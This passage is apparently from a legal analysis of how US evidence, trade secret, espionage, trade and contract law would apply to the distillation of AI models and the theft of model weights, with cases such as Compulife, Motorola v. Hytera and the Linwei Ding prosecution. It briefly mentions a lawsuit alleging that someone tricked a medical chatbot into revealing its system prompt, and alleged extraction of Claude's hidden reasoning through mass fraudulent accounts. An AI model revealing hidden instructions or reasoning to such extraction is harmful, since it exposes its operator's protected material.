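Still, judges don't reject a document merely because a government wrote it for its own purposes. In *Bridgeway v. Citibank* (2000), a federal appeals court accepted State Department human rights reports as evidence that Liberia's courts had not been fair. The objecting party had given little reason to distrust those particular reports. A defendant who could list specific errors in a document would have a stronger objection.

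If the agencies repeated what a company told them, the warning must also satisfy Rule 805, which requires a separate exception for each layer of hearsay. If an FBI analyst recorded Anthropic's count of fraudulent accounts, for example, the public records exception would cover the analyst's findings but not necessarily Anthropic's statement. Anthropic would need to prove the count separately.

The company could do that with its logs. Courts accept records that a business keeps routinely, and an engineer could explain how the company collected them. The letter to the senators probably wouldn't qualify, because lobbying isn't part of the business of running a language model. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court similarly refused to treat a train driver's statement about an accident as a routine business record, because a railway's business is running trains, not preparing for lawsuits.

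A developer with good logs therefore hardly needs the advisory, which is a poor substitute for logs. The advisory would help most where the agencies know something the developer can't see, such as which laboratory was paying a reseller. But an intelligence agency would be least willing to explain that information in open court. Agencies can usually refuse to let their employees testify in private lawsuits, and a judge may be reluctant to rely on the advisory's conclusions if nobody from the agencies will defend them.

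In a criminal case, prosecutors couldn't use official findings under this part of the rule, which allows only the defendant to use them. To convict a DeepSeek engineer, the Justice Department would need witnesses and records, whatever the FBI had published.

### Before the trial

The advisory could help more at the start of a case, when the plaintiff doesn't yet have to prove its claims with admissible evidence. The complaint only has to contain enough facts to make them plausible. If Anthropic knew that a reseller had sent suspicious traffic but wasn't sure for whom, it could quote the agencies' account of how StepFun or MiniMax bought access. A plausible complaint lets the plaintiff demand the defendant's internal documents, which often contain the useful evidence. Judges may also consider hearsay when deciding whether to grant an emergency injunction.

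The plaintiff might ask the judge to take judicial notice, which means accepting a fact without evidence because nobody could reasonably dispute it. A judge could take notice that three agencies accused DeepSeek of copying in an advisory published on 8 September 2026, but not that DeepSeek copied anything, because that is the point in dispute.

In *Lee v. City of Los Angeles* (2001), an appeals court held that the trial judge could take judicial notice that a man had signed a waiver of his right to an extradition hearing, but not that the waiver was valid. The police had confused the man, who was mentally disabled, with a fugitive and sent him to New York, where he spent two years in prison. The decision binds federal trial courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

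The warnings would help less in a dispute between two American developers. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in 2025 over trade secrets that former employees had allegedly taken, not over distillation. If one American developer sued another for training on its model's answers, the defendant could reply that the government promised action only against foreign actors in NSTM-4, and that the agencies themselves said distillation is often legitimate. Neither point would excuse a breach of contract, but they would make it hard for the plaintiff to present the case as one of national security.

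### Proving that someone knew

A document may prove that somebody had heard about alleged copying, even if it is useless as proof of the copying itself. The hearsay rule doesn't apply to a document offered to show its effect on a reader. Suppose a cloud company in Virginia rents servers to StepFun, and the company's compliance officer circulates the advisory on 9 September. A plaintiff could use the advisory to show what the company had been told by that date, even if every allegation in it turned out to be false.

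The plaintiff would have to prove that the company received the warning. Publication on a government website is weak evidence that a small reseller in Singapore read it. An internal email about the warning or a public reply to it would be much stronger evidence.

The content of the warning matters too. The agencies named six companies but no resellers, so a business that deals directly with Moonshot has learned something specific, but a reseller with 5,000 anonymous customers has learned only that some resellers have dishonest customers, which it presumably already knew. A private FBI message listing suspicious accounts would be far stronger evidence than the advisory, although the public would not hear of it.

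Knowing about a general problem often isn't enough to make a company liable. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding Islamic State. The companies knew that the group's supporters used their services, but the Supreme Court held unanimously that this did not make them liable for the attack, because they had given the group no special help and had no particular connection to the crime. A cloud company could make a similar argument about a customer that trains models on its servers.

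The argument is weaker for a reseller that strips identifying data from requests, spreads them over thousands of false accounts and opens new ones after each ban. Its methods are better evidence of knowledge than any advisory, but the advisory would still make it harder to claim that they were ordinary privacy measures. How much a business must know before it is liable depends on the law, and export law has its own definition of "knowledge".

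### What officials think the law means

Kratsios called unauthorised distillation unacceptable, and the agencies said that the six companies had violated the developers' terms of use. A court would not have to defer to either opinion.

Until 2024, federal judges often had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute that it administered. The Supreme Court ended this requirement in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges may still find an agency's view persuasive if the agency has relevant expertise and explains its reasoning carefully, an approach that dates to *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944). Even under this approach, judges would have little reason to find the advisory persuasive, because the agencies are experts in computer intrusions rather than in contracts between software companies and their customers, and they offered no legal analysis of the terms.

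The government's opinion counts for no more in a criminal case. The Supreme Court said in *Abramski v. United States* (2014) that criminal laws are "for courts, not for the Government, to construe". If the Justice Department charged someone with fraud or trade secret theft for distilling a model, it would have to persuade the judge that the statute covers distillation, and calling it "theft" in a press release would not help.

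### Whether a named company can fight back

MiniMax might prefer to sue the agencies and ask a court to declare the advisory wrong. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", roughly those without a rational basis in the evidence. But unless another statute provides for review, a court can consider only "final agency action". Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if the agency has completed its decision-making and the action determines someone's rights or obligations or has other legal consequences.

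An advisory easily meets the first condition, because the agencies published it and were not asking for comments. The second is harder to meet. The closest precedent concerns a 2011 report on gangs by an FBI-run centre, which described the Juggalos, fans of the rap group Insane Clown Posse, as a "loosely-organized hybrid gang". Several fans and the group's two members sued the Justice Department. One fan said a state trooper had detained him because of a Juggalo symbol on his truck. Another said the army had turned him away over his tattoos, and the musicians said a venue had cancelled their concert.

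In *Parsons v. Department of Justice* (2017), a federal appeals court refused to review the report. It accepted that the label might have hurt the plaintiffs, but held that the report did not require the trooper, the army or the venue to do anything, and that they had made their own decisions. The agencies could make the same argument about a cloud company that drops MiniMax after reading the advisory.

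This can seem unfair, because a business can challenge a modest fine but not an official accusation that may do it more harm. But if courts could review every harmful statement, the government would need to prepare for a lawsuit each time it warned the public about a contaminated medicine or a new type of fraud. Courts have made review depend on whether a statement has legal consequences, which is at least a fairly clear test.

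Xiaomi successfully challenged a Pentagon listing in 2021. In the last week of Trump's first term, the Pentagon put the phone maker on a list of Chinese military companies. Under an earlier executive order, the listing would have barred Americans from buying its shares. The Pentagon relied mainly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and on an award its founder had received from a Chinese ministry. In March a federal judge, Rudolph Contreras, blocked the listing with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while a case continues. He found the evidence inadequate and noted that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics. The Pentagon stopped defending the listing and removed Xiaomi in May.

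Xiaomi could get a court to rule on the evidence against it because its listing by the Pentagon had legal consequences for investors. No court had to rule on the FBI's evidence against the Juggalos, which may have been no better.

More recent cases over the Pentagon's current blacklist, kept under Section 1260H of a 2021 statute, have gone both ways. On 7 August 2026, Judge James Boasberg blocked the listing of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese pharmaceutical services company. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), he found all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient. The drone maker DJI lost its case, and another law firm, White & Case, warns that courts strongly defer to agencies' findings on national security.

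Alibaba is now challenging its Pentagon listing in a federal court in California, where it sued on 23 June (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense*, 2026). The company called the listing arbitrary and capricious and said it had already lost business partners because of the label (Cabili, *Alibaba sues the Pentagon*, 2026). On 26 October the judge granted a preliminary injunction against a related restriction on Pentagon contracts (Baptista and Chen, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*, 2026).

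The restriction, part of a law that took effect this year, barred the Pentagon from doing business with firms that lobbied for Alibaba, so lobbyists had to choose between Alibaba and American defence contractors. Some influential Washington firms dropped their Chinese clients. The judge has not ruled on the listing itself, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *阿里巴巴起诉美国防部获胜，特朗普政府一项禁令被叫停* (2026).

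Anthropic's accusations should not matter much in that case, because a court normally judges an agency's decision on the material the agency had at the time. The Pentagon listed Alibaba on 8 June, two days before Anthropic wrote its letter and three months before the advisory, so neither document can justify the decision if the original evidence was insufficient. The Pentagon could make a new decision that relies on both documents. It would then need to explain why training a commercial model on Claude's answers makes Alibaba a military company, and the advisory's general claims about the Chinese military might not be enough.

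A company that the government has only named, and not listed, has few legal options. It can't sue the United States for defamation, because Congress kept the government's immunity from libel and slander claims. A constitutional claim is also difficult because of *Paul v. Davis* (1976). In that case, the police had sent about 800 shopkeepers a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included a man whom no court had convicted. The Supreme Court held that damage to his reputation, without the loss of some other legal right, did not violate his right to due process. A foreign company with no real presence in the United States would have trouble claiming that right at all.

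DeepSeek could also ask the agencies to correct the advisory under the Information Quality Act, a short law from 2000 on the accuracy of government publications. It has an obvious correction to request in the entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the agencies would judge the request themselves, and a federal appeals court held in 2006 that the act gives nobody an enforceable right to accurate information.

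A Chinese developer accused of training on Claude's answers could, in principle, sue Anthropic for defamation. The February post and the September report are riskier for Anthropic than the June letter, because the law strongly protects statements made to legislators. But truth is a complete defence, and Anthropic would be entitled to look for evidence of it, so the developer would have to let Anthropic's lawyers examine its training data.

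## Trade secret law, civil and criminal

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner of a trade secret can sue in federal court anyone who took it. AI companies are turning to trade secret suits partly because they have few other intellectual property rights in their technology, according to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. They usually sue former employees and the competitors that hired them. The act is well suited to the theft of weights but poorly suited to distillation, and no American developer appears to have used it against a Chinese company over distillation.

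### What an owner must prove

To win, the owner must prove that:

1. the information is secret, meaning that competitors don't generally know it and can't readily work it out by proper means;
2. it has economic value because it is secret;
3. the owner took "reasonable measures" to keep it secret;
4. the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it, and knew or had reason to know that it came from improper means.

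The U.S. Code's definition of "improper means" includes theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy. It excludes independent discovery and reverse engineering, which is studying a finished product to learn how it works.

Reasonable measures are ordinary precautions, such as confidentiality agreements, passwords and limits on who can open a file. Courts don't require these precautions to be perfect. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), a manufacturer of printing presses had lent its drawings to suppliers, and Judge Richard Posner refused to hold that this ended its claim. He reasoned that companies would invest less in new methods if protecting them required extravagant precautions that slowed their work.

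The burden of proof can decide a case even when the theft is obvious. In *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026), a Ninth Circuit decision that binds federal trial courts in California, three engineers had taken thousands of confidential documents from Comet, which makes chip-manufacturing components. They gave XP, their new employer, complete designs in nine days. A jury awarded Comet $40 million, but the appeals court ordered a new trial in July because the trial judge had told jurors that XP had to prove the secrets were readily ascertainable, meaning that someone could lawfully obtain or reverse-engineer them "without significant difficulty, effort, or expense". Under the federal act, Comet had to prove that they weren't. Comet has since asked the Supreme Court for more time to seek review.

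### Stolen weights

If an OpenAI employee copied the weights of an unreleased model onto a drive and gave it to a Chinese competitor, OpenAI would have little trouble proving the first two elements. Nobody outside the company and its hosting providers has the weights of its unreleased models, and customers pay to use models that they could run themselves if they had the weights.

A customer also can't readily work out a model's weights from its answers. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer from each of two small OpenAI models through the API for less than $20, but a large model has many layers, and OpenAI changed its API afterwards.

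Most of the argument would be about whether the developer took reasonable measures to keep the weights secret. The defendant's lawyers would ask how many employees could copy them, whether anyone logged the transfer, and why the developer had ignored official security guidance. A developer might lose on this point if it let hundreds of engineers download weights to their laptops, but should not if it had good security and a foreign intelligence service stole the weights anyway.

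The employee broke a duty of secrecy, which counts as improper means. The competitor is also liable if it knew or had reason to know this, and a company that receives an unreleased OpenAI model on a portable drive could hardly claim that it had no reason to know. Acquiring the secret is enough for liability, so OpenAI wouldn't have to prove that the competitor had run the model.

Comet sought damages equal to the research and development costs that XP had avoided, because XP had not released any product based on Comet's secrets. For a leading AI model, those costs could run to billions of dollars. Appeals courts disagree about whether an owner can collect all of the avoided costs and also get an order against further use. Judge David Hamilton, who wrote the opinion in *Comet*, said in a separate concurrence that an owner can. The federal appeals court in New York took a narrower view in 2023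 and threw out an award of $285 million.

If the thief publishes the file, acting quickly matters more to the owner than recovering money. Once anyone can download the file, it is no longer secret, and the owner may have a claim only against the people who leaked it. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court refused to uphold an injunction against a man who had posted a program for decrypting DVDs, because the program had already spread to many other websites. A developer whose weights appeared on a file-sharing network would face the same difficulty within days.

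### Answers sold to the public

In a distillation case, the developer would first have to identify the secret that the copier took. It can't be the weights, because the copier never receives them. Ordinary answers are an equally poor candidate, because developers sell them to anyone who accepts the terms of use, and customers may publish them or quote them in court.

The developer could argue that the secret is the model's overall behaviour, which no single answer reveals, but buying a product and studying its behaviour is roughly what reverse engineering means. The legal article *Reverse Engineering* quotes Posner's remark that "it is perfectly lawful to 'steal' a firm's trade secret by reverse engineering". This rule is part of a trade-off with patent law. An inventor who publishes an invention in a patent can stop others from using it for about 20 years, while one who keeps it secret has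 no protection against a competitor who figures it out.

The developer's best reply is that the copier lied to get the product. Under the official comment to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that most states have adopted, reverse engineering is lawful only if the product was acquired by "fair and honest means", such as buying it on the open market. A laboratory that uses false names, hides its location and opens a new account after every ban would struggle to meet that condition. Federal trade secret law also lists misrepresentation as an improper means.

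This reply is sound but incomplete, because deception isn't trade secret theft unless there is a secret to steal. Someone who gets a library card under a false name hasn't stolen a secret by reading the library's books. A promise not to copy something doesn't make it secret either. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal judge in California dismissed a trade secret claim against a company that had reverse-engineered software in breach of its licence. The judge held that the breach did not turn reverse engineering into improper means, although the software's owner could still sue for breach of contract.

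*Comet* adds a problem for developers, since they would have to prove that a copier couldn't get the alleged secret without significant difficulty, effort or expense. Take the earlier estimate of 57.6 billion tokens for the alleged Alibaba campaign and an average price of $10 per million:

57,600 million tokens ÷ 1 million × $10 = $576,000

That is very little money for Alibaba. Anthropic could answer that the campaign also took thousands of fraudulent accounts, considerable engineering and the computing power to train on the result. But Alibaba's lawyers would certainly quote Kratsios's complaint about how cheap distillation is, since the trade secret looks weaker to a court when Congress is told that distillation is easy.

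California's trade secret law is more favorable to plaintiffs on this point. The defendant has to prove that the information was readily ascertainable, and the Ninth Circuit cited a ruling that this defense helps only a defendant who actually learned the information by readily available means. But a plaintiff under California law must identify its secrets with reasonable particularity before it can demand documents about them. The Ninth Circuit held in 2025 that the federal act has no such rule. Farella Braun + Martel's *Who Bears the Burden of Proving Whether Trade Secrets Are Readily Ascertainable?* suggests that plaintiffs who had preferred purely federal claims may now have to reconsider. A developer with only a vague idea of its secret would have difficulty under either law.

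Hidden reasoning, which Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly extracted from Claude, has a much stronger claim to trade secret protection than ordinary answers. Anthropic had kept it from the public, it is valuable for training, and extracting it meant defeating a measure designed to conceal it. The companies would probably reply that the measure wasn't reasonable if Claude would reveal its reasoning when asked. They might add that each piece of reasoning was about their own question. Still, this would be the best claim for a developer that wanted to test trade secret law against a distiller.

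OpenEvidence, a smaller company that makes a chatbot for doctors, tried something similar in February 2025, when it sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical. It alleged that someone at Pathway had signed in with a doctor's credentials and tricked the chatbot into revealing its system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide its answers. The court doesn't appear to have ruled on whether this was misappropriation.

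### Forty-three million insurance quotes

The most useful precedent for developers is a case about life insurance quotes. Compulife, a Florida company, keeps a database of life insurance premiums. Anyone can get free quotes on its website by entering an age, a state of health and a few other details. In 2016 a hacker working for a competitor used a program to request quotes for every combination of details in two ZIP codes. The program collected more than 43 million quotes, which the competitor used on its own websites.

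In *Compulife v. Newman*, the trial judge found no misappropriation because each insurance quote in the database was public. The federal appeals court in Atlanta disagreed in 2020. It held that a database can stay secret even if every entry is available on request, and that using a bot to collect more than any human could may be improper means. Compulife won on this point after a second trial, and the appeals court upheld the finding in 2024.

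Developers can draw a favorable comparison with Compulife, in which a bot collected quotes from a website that required no account. The alleged Alibaba campaign involved fewer exchanges than the number of quotes taken from Compulife, but it lasted six weeks and relied on false accounts. If mass collection was improper in Compulife, it seems at least as bad here.

The comparison has two weak points. First, each quote was an entry in Compulife's database, so the competitor obtained a large piece of the database. Claude's answers are not pieces of its weights, so someone who collects 28.8 million of them has not obtained the weights.

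Anthropic also permits more than Compulife did. Compulife invited people to look up quotes by hand, and the court reasoned that this permission did not extend to a robot. Anthropic sells API access so that software can send requests, and a large business may legitimately send millions, so volume alone can't be improper means. Anthropic would have to rely on the deception instead, and would again face the question of what secret the deception uncovered.

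*Compulife* also isn't binding in California. A court there could follow it for a narrower claim, such as one over hidden reasoning that a copier extracted in bulk. For a claim over the model's ordinary answers, the developer would need a judge to extend the decision considerably.

### Blaming the company

An owner who can prove a theft must still connect it to the defendant, which xAI failed to do. It sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that former employees had taken secrets about its chatbot Grok and that OpenAI had encouraged them. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI try again. xAI then focused on Xuechen Li, a senior engineer whom OpenAI had been recruiting.

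On 15 June Lin dismissed the new version too, this time without allowing another attempt. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), she found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) summarised the ruling as saying that asking a recruit about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. Lin decided that xAI had not plausibly accused OpenAI, without finding Li innocent. The case therefore ended before xAI could use the courts to search OpenAI's files.

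Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in the same court less than four weeks later, shows how a plaintiff can draft a complaint to get around this problem. The case concerns consumer devices, not AI models. Apple named two former employees as defendants, one of them now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, and accused OpenAI itself of a "coordinated pattern of misconduct at an institutional level", according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026). If a senior executive took part, the company will find it harder to claim it didn't know. OpenAI denied having or wanting Apple's secrets and asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that Apple had not identified the secrets or plausibly alleged misappropriation, according to iClarified's *OpenAI Asks Court to Dismiss Apple Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Prejudice* (2026). A hearing was set for 1 October.

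Knowledge would be easier to prove in a distillation case, at least if the requests didn't come through a reseller. Someone who automates millions of requests for an employer is plainly acting deliberately.

xAI would also have had trouble later on. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* asks how a plaintiff could show that a particular stolen file or method had influenced anything inside a finished model. Training mixes thousands of decisions into one set of numbers, and nobody can point to the number that came from a stolen memo. Stolen weights leave better evidence. A company that runs them unchanged will produce the same probabilities for the same words as the original, and even after some retraining the resemblance may be too close for coincidence.

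### Two federal crimes

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes the theft of trade secrets a crime and punishes it more severely if the thief intends to help a foreign government.

| | Economic espionage (section 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Intent or knowledge | That the offence will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent of one | To benefit someone other than the owner economically, knowing or intending that the owner will be harmed |
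| Maximum prison term per count | 15 years | 10 years |
| Maximum fine for a person | $5 million | $250,000 |
| Maximum fine for an organisation | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

Attempts and conspiracies are also crimes. A fine of three times the value of a leading model's weights could be enormous, but prosecutors have to prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt.

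The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows how much the element of foreign benefit can matter. Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on its supercomputing data centres. In spring 2022 he began copying internal documents about them into the notes application on his work laptop. He converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded 1,255 documents to a personal cloud account in about a year, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Google did not discover these uploads until December 2023.

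While still at Google, Ding became involved with Rongshu, a Chinese company that offered to make him its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to train large AI models in China. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), he also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government.

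At the trial in January 2026, his lawyer argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets and that prosecutors were turning Google's workplace rules into criminal law (Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026)). The jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts, seven for each offence. The verdict is encouraging for AI developers because, to convict him of theft, the jurors had to accept that Google's security was reasonable even though it had missed the uploads for more than a year.

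Judge Vince Chhabria upheld Ding's theft convictions but acquitted him of economic espionage on 20 August. Prosecutors had based the theft charges on uploads that ended in spring 2023, but most of their evidence about the Chinese government came from that autumn. Chhabria also doubted what the later evidence proved, writing that Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

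The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* concluded that the government had proved theft but not a link to a foreign state. That is fair, though part of the problem was how prosecutors had presented the case. Ding downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, after his dealings with Chinese officials' programmes had begun. His lawyer said in court that prosecutors could have solved the timing problem with "a few sentences" about those downloads. Chhabria had also ruled earlier that the statute is broad enough to cover thefts that no foreign government sponsored.

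On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The seven remaining counts had carried a combined maximum of 70 years. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine that Miller gives as $2,500 and Business Today as $25,000. His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss. Anyone who copies a file can make this argument, since the owner still has the original, so it could also reduce the sentence of someone who steals model weights.

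Ding's sentence was light even for a theft case. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who pleaded guilty to one count over missile-detection technology, got 46 months, according to the Justice Department. Ding is appealing his conviction. The court did not penalize the Chinese companies in the case, but MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network in October.

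Prosecutors had less success against the Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company. The Justice Department charged it with economic espionage in 2012, accusing it of buying stolen DuPont methods for making a white pigment. The two sides then argued for years over whether the government had properly served the summons. The trial began on 7 July 2026, and six days later the department permanently dropped the charges without explaining why (Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*). The engineer in California who sold Pangang the secrets was sentenced to 15 years in prison in 2014.

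The case may still help later prosecutors. A federal rule adopted in 2016, partly because of Pangang, makes it easier to serve foreign companies. The Ninth Circuit also twice rejected Pangang's claim of immunity.

No prosecutor seems to have charged anyone under the Economic Espionage Act for distillation. A prosecutor would face the same doubts about secrecy as a civil plaintiff, and would have to meet a higher standard of proof. For economic espionage, the government would also have to show that the defendant intended to benefit the Chinese state, or at least knew that the state would benefit. The September advisory's phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness" falls far short of that, because officials may know about a private company's plan without benefiting from it. A company that hopes to sell its model to ministries would be in a position more similar to Ding's.

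The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so an engineer in Hangzhou charged with trade secret theft can avoid an American prison by staying out of the United States and countries that would extradite them there. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who sought aircraft engine secrets, travelled to Belgium in 2018. Belgium extradited him, and a judge in Ohio later sentenced him to 20 years.

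### Suing a company in China

American trade secret law can apply to conduct abroad. The main precedent is *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera*. Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, hired three engineers from Motorola's office in Malaysia, who brought thousands of confidential documents and computer code with them. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Chicago held that the Defend Trade Secrets Act covers foreign conduct if "an act in furtherance of the offense" took place in the United States. Hytera met this test by promoting the radios at American trade shows. The court upheld $407 million in trade secret damages, including profits from sales in other countries.

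A theft of weights from a data centre in Virginia would easily meet this test. Advertising the stolen model to American programmers would probably meet it too. In a distillation case, the copier's requests usually reach servers in the United States, so geography is likely to be the developer's smallest obstacle.

The developer first has to deliver the lawsuit to the defendant. Under the Hague Service Convention, it sends translated papers to China's justice ministry, which can take a year or more to pass them on. American judges disagree about whether a plaintiff may use email instead, because China objects to service by post and the treaty doesn't mention email. If the ministry has sent no certificate after six months, despite the plaintiff's reasonable efforts to get one, the judge may proceed without it. A defendant with an American subsidiary is often easier to serve.

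Getting evidence from China is the next obstacle. A 2021 Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts without official permission. American judges often order companies to produce the data anyway, and can let the jury hold a refusal against them. This weakens a company's defense, but has little effect if the company has decided to ignore the case.

A Chinese company that ignores a US trade secret suit will probably lose by default. The glassmaker PPG won a judgment of about $26 million against Jiangsu Tie Mao Glass, which had taken no part in the suit until PPG asked for a default judgment. Collecting the money is harder, because the United States has no treaty with China on enforcing court judgments. Some Chinese courts have enforced American judgments since 2017, but 2021 guidance from China's highest court excluded intellectual property and unfair competition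 cases from its general rules on enforcing foreign judgments. Trade secrets fall under unfair competition in Chinese law.

The developer must therefore look for assets somewhere else. This makes the accused companies very different as defendants:

- Alibaba sells to American businesses and runs data centres in the United States, so a court could seize property or payments there.
- MiniMax and Z.AI listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and may keep money there. Hong Kong's courts enforce foreign money judgments, but only if the defendant was present in the foreign country or had accepted its courts' authority, and they refuse to enforce multiplied damages.
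- DeepSeek gives its models away and has no obvious American property beyond what customers pay for its API.

The Hytera case shows that an American court can put pressure on a company that has business to lose. In April 2024, the trial judge banned Hytera from selling two-way radios anywhere in the world and fined it $1 million a day for pursuing a competing lawsuit in Shenzhen against her orders. Hytera moved to withdraw the Chinese suit, and the appeals court suspended the penalties about two weeks later. In 2025, the company pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal Motorola's trade secrets. Hytera had customers and dealers in the United States and apparently wanted to keep them. A laboratory whose users download its weights for free has much less reason to obey an American court.

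### Import bans

A company that can't collect damages can sometimes keep a foreign competitor's product out of the country. Under Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930, the US International Trade Commission can ban imports that involve unfair competition and injure an American industry. Customs officers enforce the ban at the border, even if the foreign company has no American assets or never appears to defend itself. The president can overrule a ban for policy reasons within 60 days.

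The US International Trade Commission can ban imports made with stolen trade secrets even if the theft took place entirely abroad. In *TianRui v. ITC* (2011), a federal appeals court let the commission ban railway wheels made by a Chinese company. The company had hired nine people in China from a foundry there that used a secret American process.

Unlike railway wheels, AI models enter the country over the internet. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a company's staff in Pakistan designed plastic teeth aligners and sent the digital designs to Texas, where the company printed the physical models used to make the aligners. The commission tried to ban the transmissions. The same appeals court held that the commission lacked that power because the statute covers the importation of "articles", which the court interpreted as material things. One judge dissented, and the full court declined to rehear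 the case.

The commission therefore can't stop an American from downloading Kimi's weights or sending a question to DeepSeek's API. The ruling applies equally to weights stolen from an American server, so even a developer with the strongest possible trade secret claim can't use this remedy against a download.

If a Chinese manufacturer sold Americans a physical product with a stolen model inside, such as a robot or a laptop, the commission could ban its import, provided the developer proved the theft and the injury to an American industry. This power may become more useful as models are built into cars and household devices. When people use a model through a browser, customs officers have no shipment to inspect.

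## Contract, computer access, fraud and copyright claims over distillation

A developer that sues for breach of contract or fraud doesn't have to identify a secret. The need to identify one is the main weakness of a trade secret claim over a model's ordinary answers. The developer can instead base its claim on how the copier got access or what the copier did with the answers.

If a laboratory in Shanghai opened 10,000 accounts with Anthropic under false names, collected 10 million answers from Claude and trained a rival model on them, Anthropic or a federal prosecutor could consider at least five claims.

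| Claim | Who can bring it | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The developer | The laboratory accepted the terms and broke them, the developer kept its own side, and it suffered a loss |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The developer or prosecutors | The laboratory intentionally used a computer without authorisation, or went beyond its authorisation, and obtained information. A developer also needs a loss of at least $5,000 within a year |
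| Wire fraud | Prosecutors | The laboratory used electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property by lying about something important |
| Copyright infringement | The copyright owner, or prosecutors if it was wilful | Someone owns a valid copyright, and the laboratory copied protected expression |
| Circumvention | Anyone it injures, or prosecutors if it was wilful and for gain | The laboratory got around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work |

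News reports often confuse these legal claims. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of violating "corporate law", but the passage it quoted from Anthropic concerned terms of service and regional restrictions. Breaking those terms and restrictions is a private wrong, which the government can't prosecute. LawAI, a legal research institute, objects to calling such violations theft, because the word would then cover every customer who ignores a website's rules.

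### Who accepted the terms

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) collects the clauses that developers used in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI's customers could not use its output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic's consumer terms barred products that "supplant or compete with our Services", and Google's terms for the Gemini API barred models that "compete with the Services". Companies revise these terms often, so a plaintiff has to rely on the version in force when the defendant used the model.

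The Shanghai laboratory might argue that it doesn't compete with Anthropic, which refuses to sell Claude in China. That argument could succeed for a model sold only to Chinese customers, but not for one that programmers in California can use. Anthropic's 2024 clause also expressly covered training AI models.

An employee who clicks "I agree" under a false name has still agreed, and if the employee was acting for the laboratory, the laboratory is bound too. Henderson and Lemley doubt that most of these terms are enforceable, but they concede that American courts require very little to find that a contract exists. A visible link to the terms is often enough, and users had to accept Claude's terms before opening an account.

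A laboratory that buys access through a reseller may not be bound by Anthropic's terms. If the laboratory told the reseller to open the accounts, Anthropic can argue that the reseller was the laboratory's agent. But a reseller that sells to anyone is an independent merchant, and its customer may never have seen the terms. Henderson and Lemley point out that the terms bind only those who deal with the AI company and don't "run with" the output. Someone who finds Claude's answers online is therefore not bound by them.

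Anthropic could instead sue the laboratory for inducing the reseller to break its contract. It would have to prove that the laboratory knew about the contract and meant to cause the breach. The six companies named in the September advisory can no longer credibly claim ignorance of American developers' terms. Thomson Reuters made such a claim against ROSS Intelligence, a legal research start-up whose contractor had used Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database.

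The claim is weaker if the laboratory buys old conversations. *License to Distill*, an analysis by the investment firm Variant, gives the example of a Claude user who sells records of their own sessions through a browser extension. If the user broke the terms before the buyer appeared, the buyer didn't induce the breach.

### What a breach is worth

Contract damages normally cover the plaintiff's loss, not the defendant's gain. At 2,000 tokens per exchange and an average price of $10 per million tokens, the laboratory's 10 million answers would cost

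10,000,000 × 2,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × $10 = $200,000

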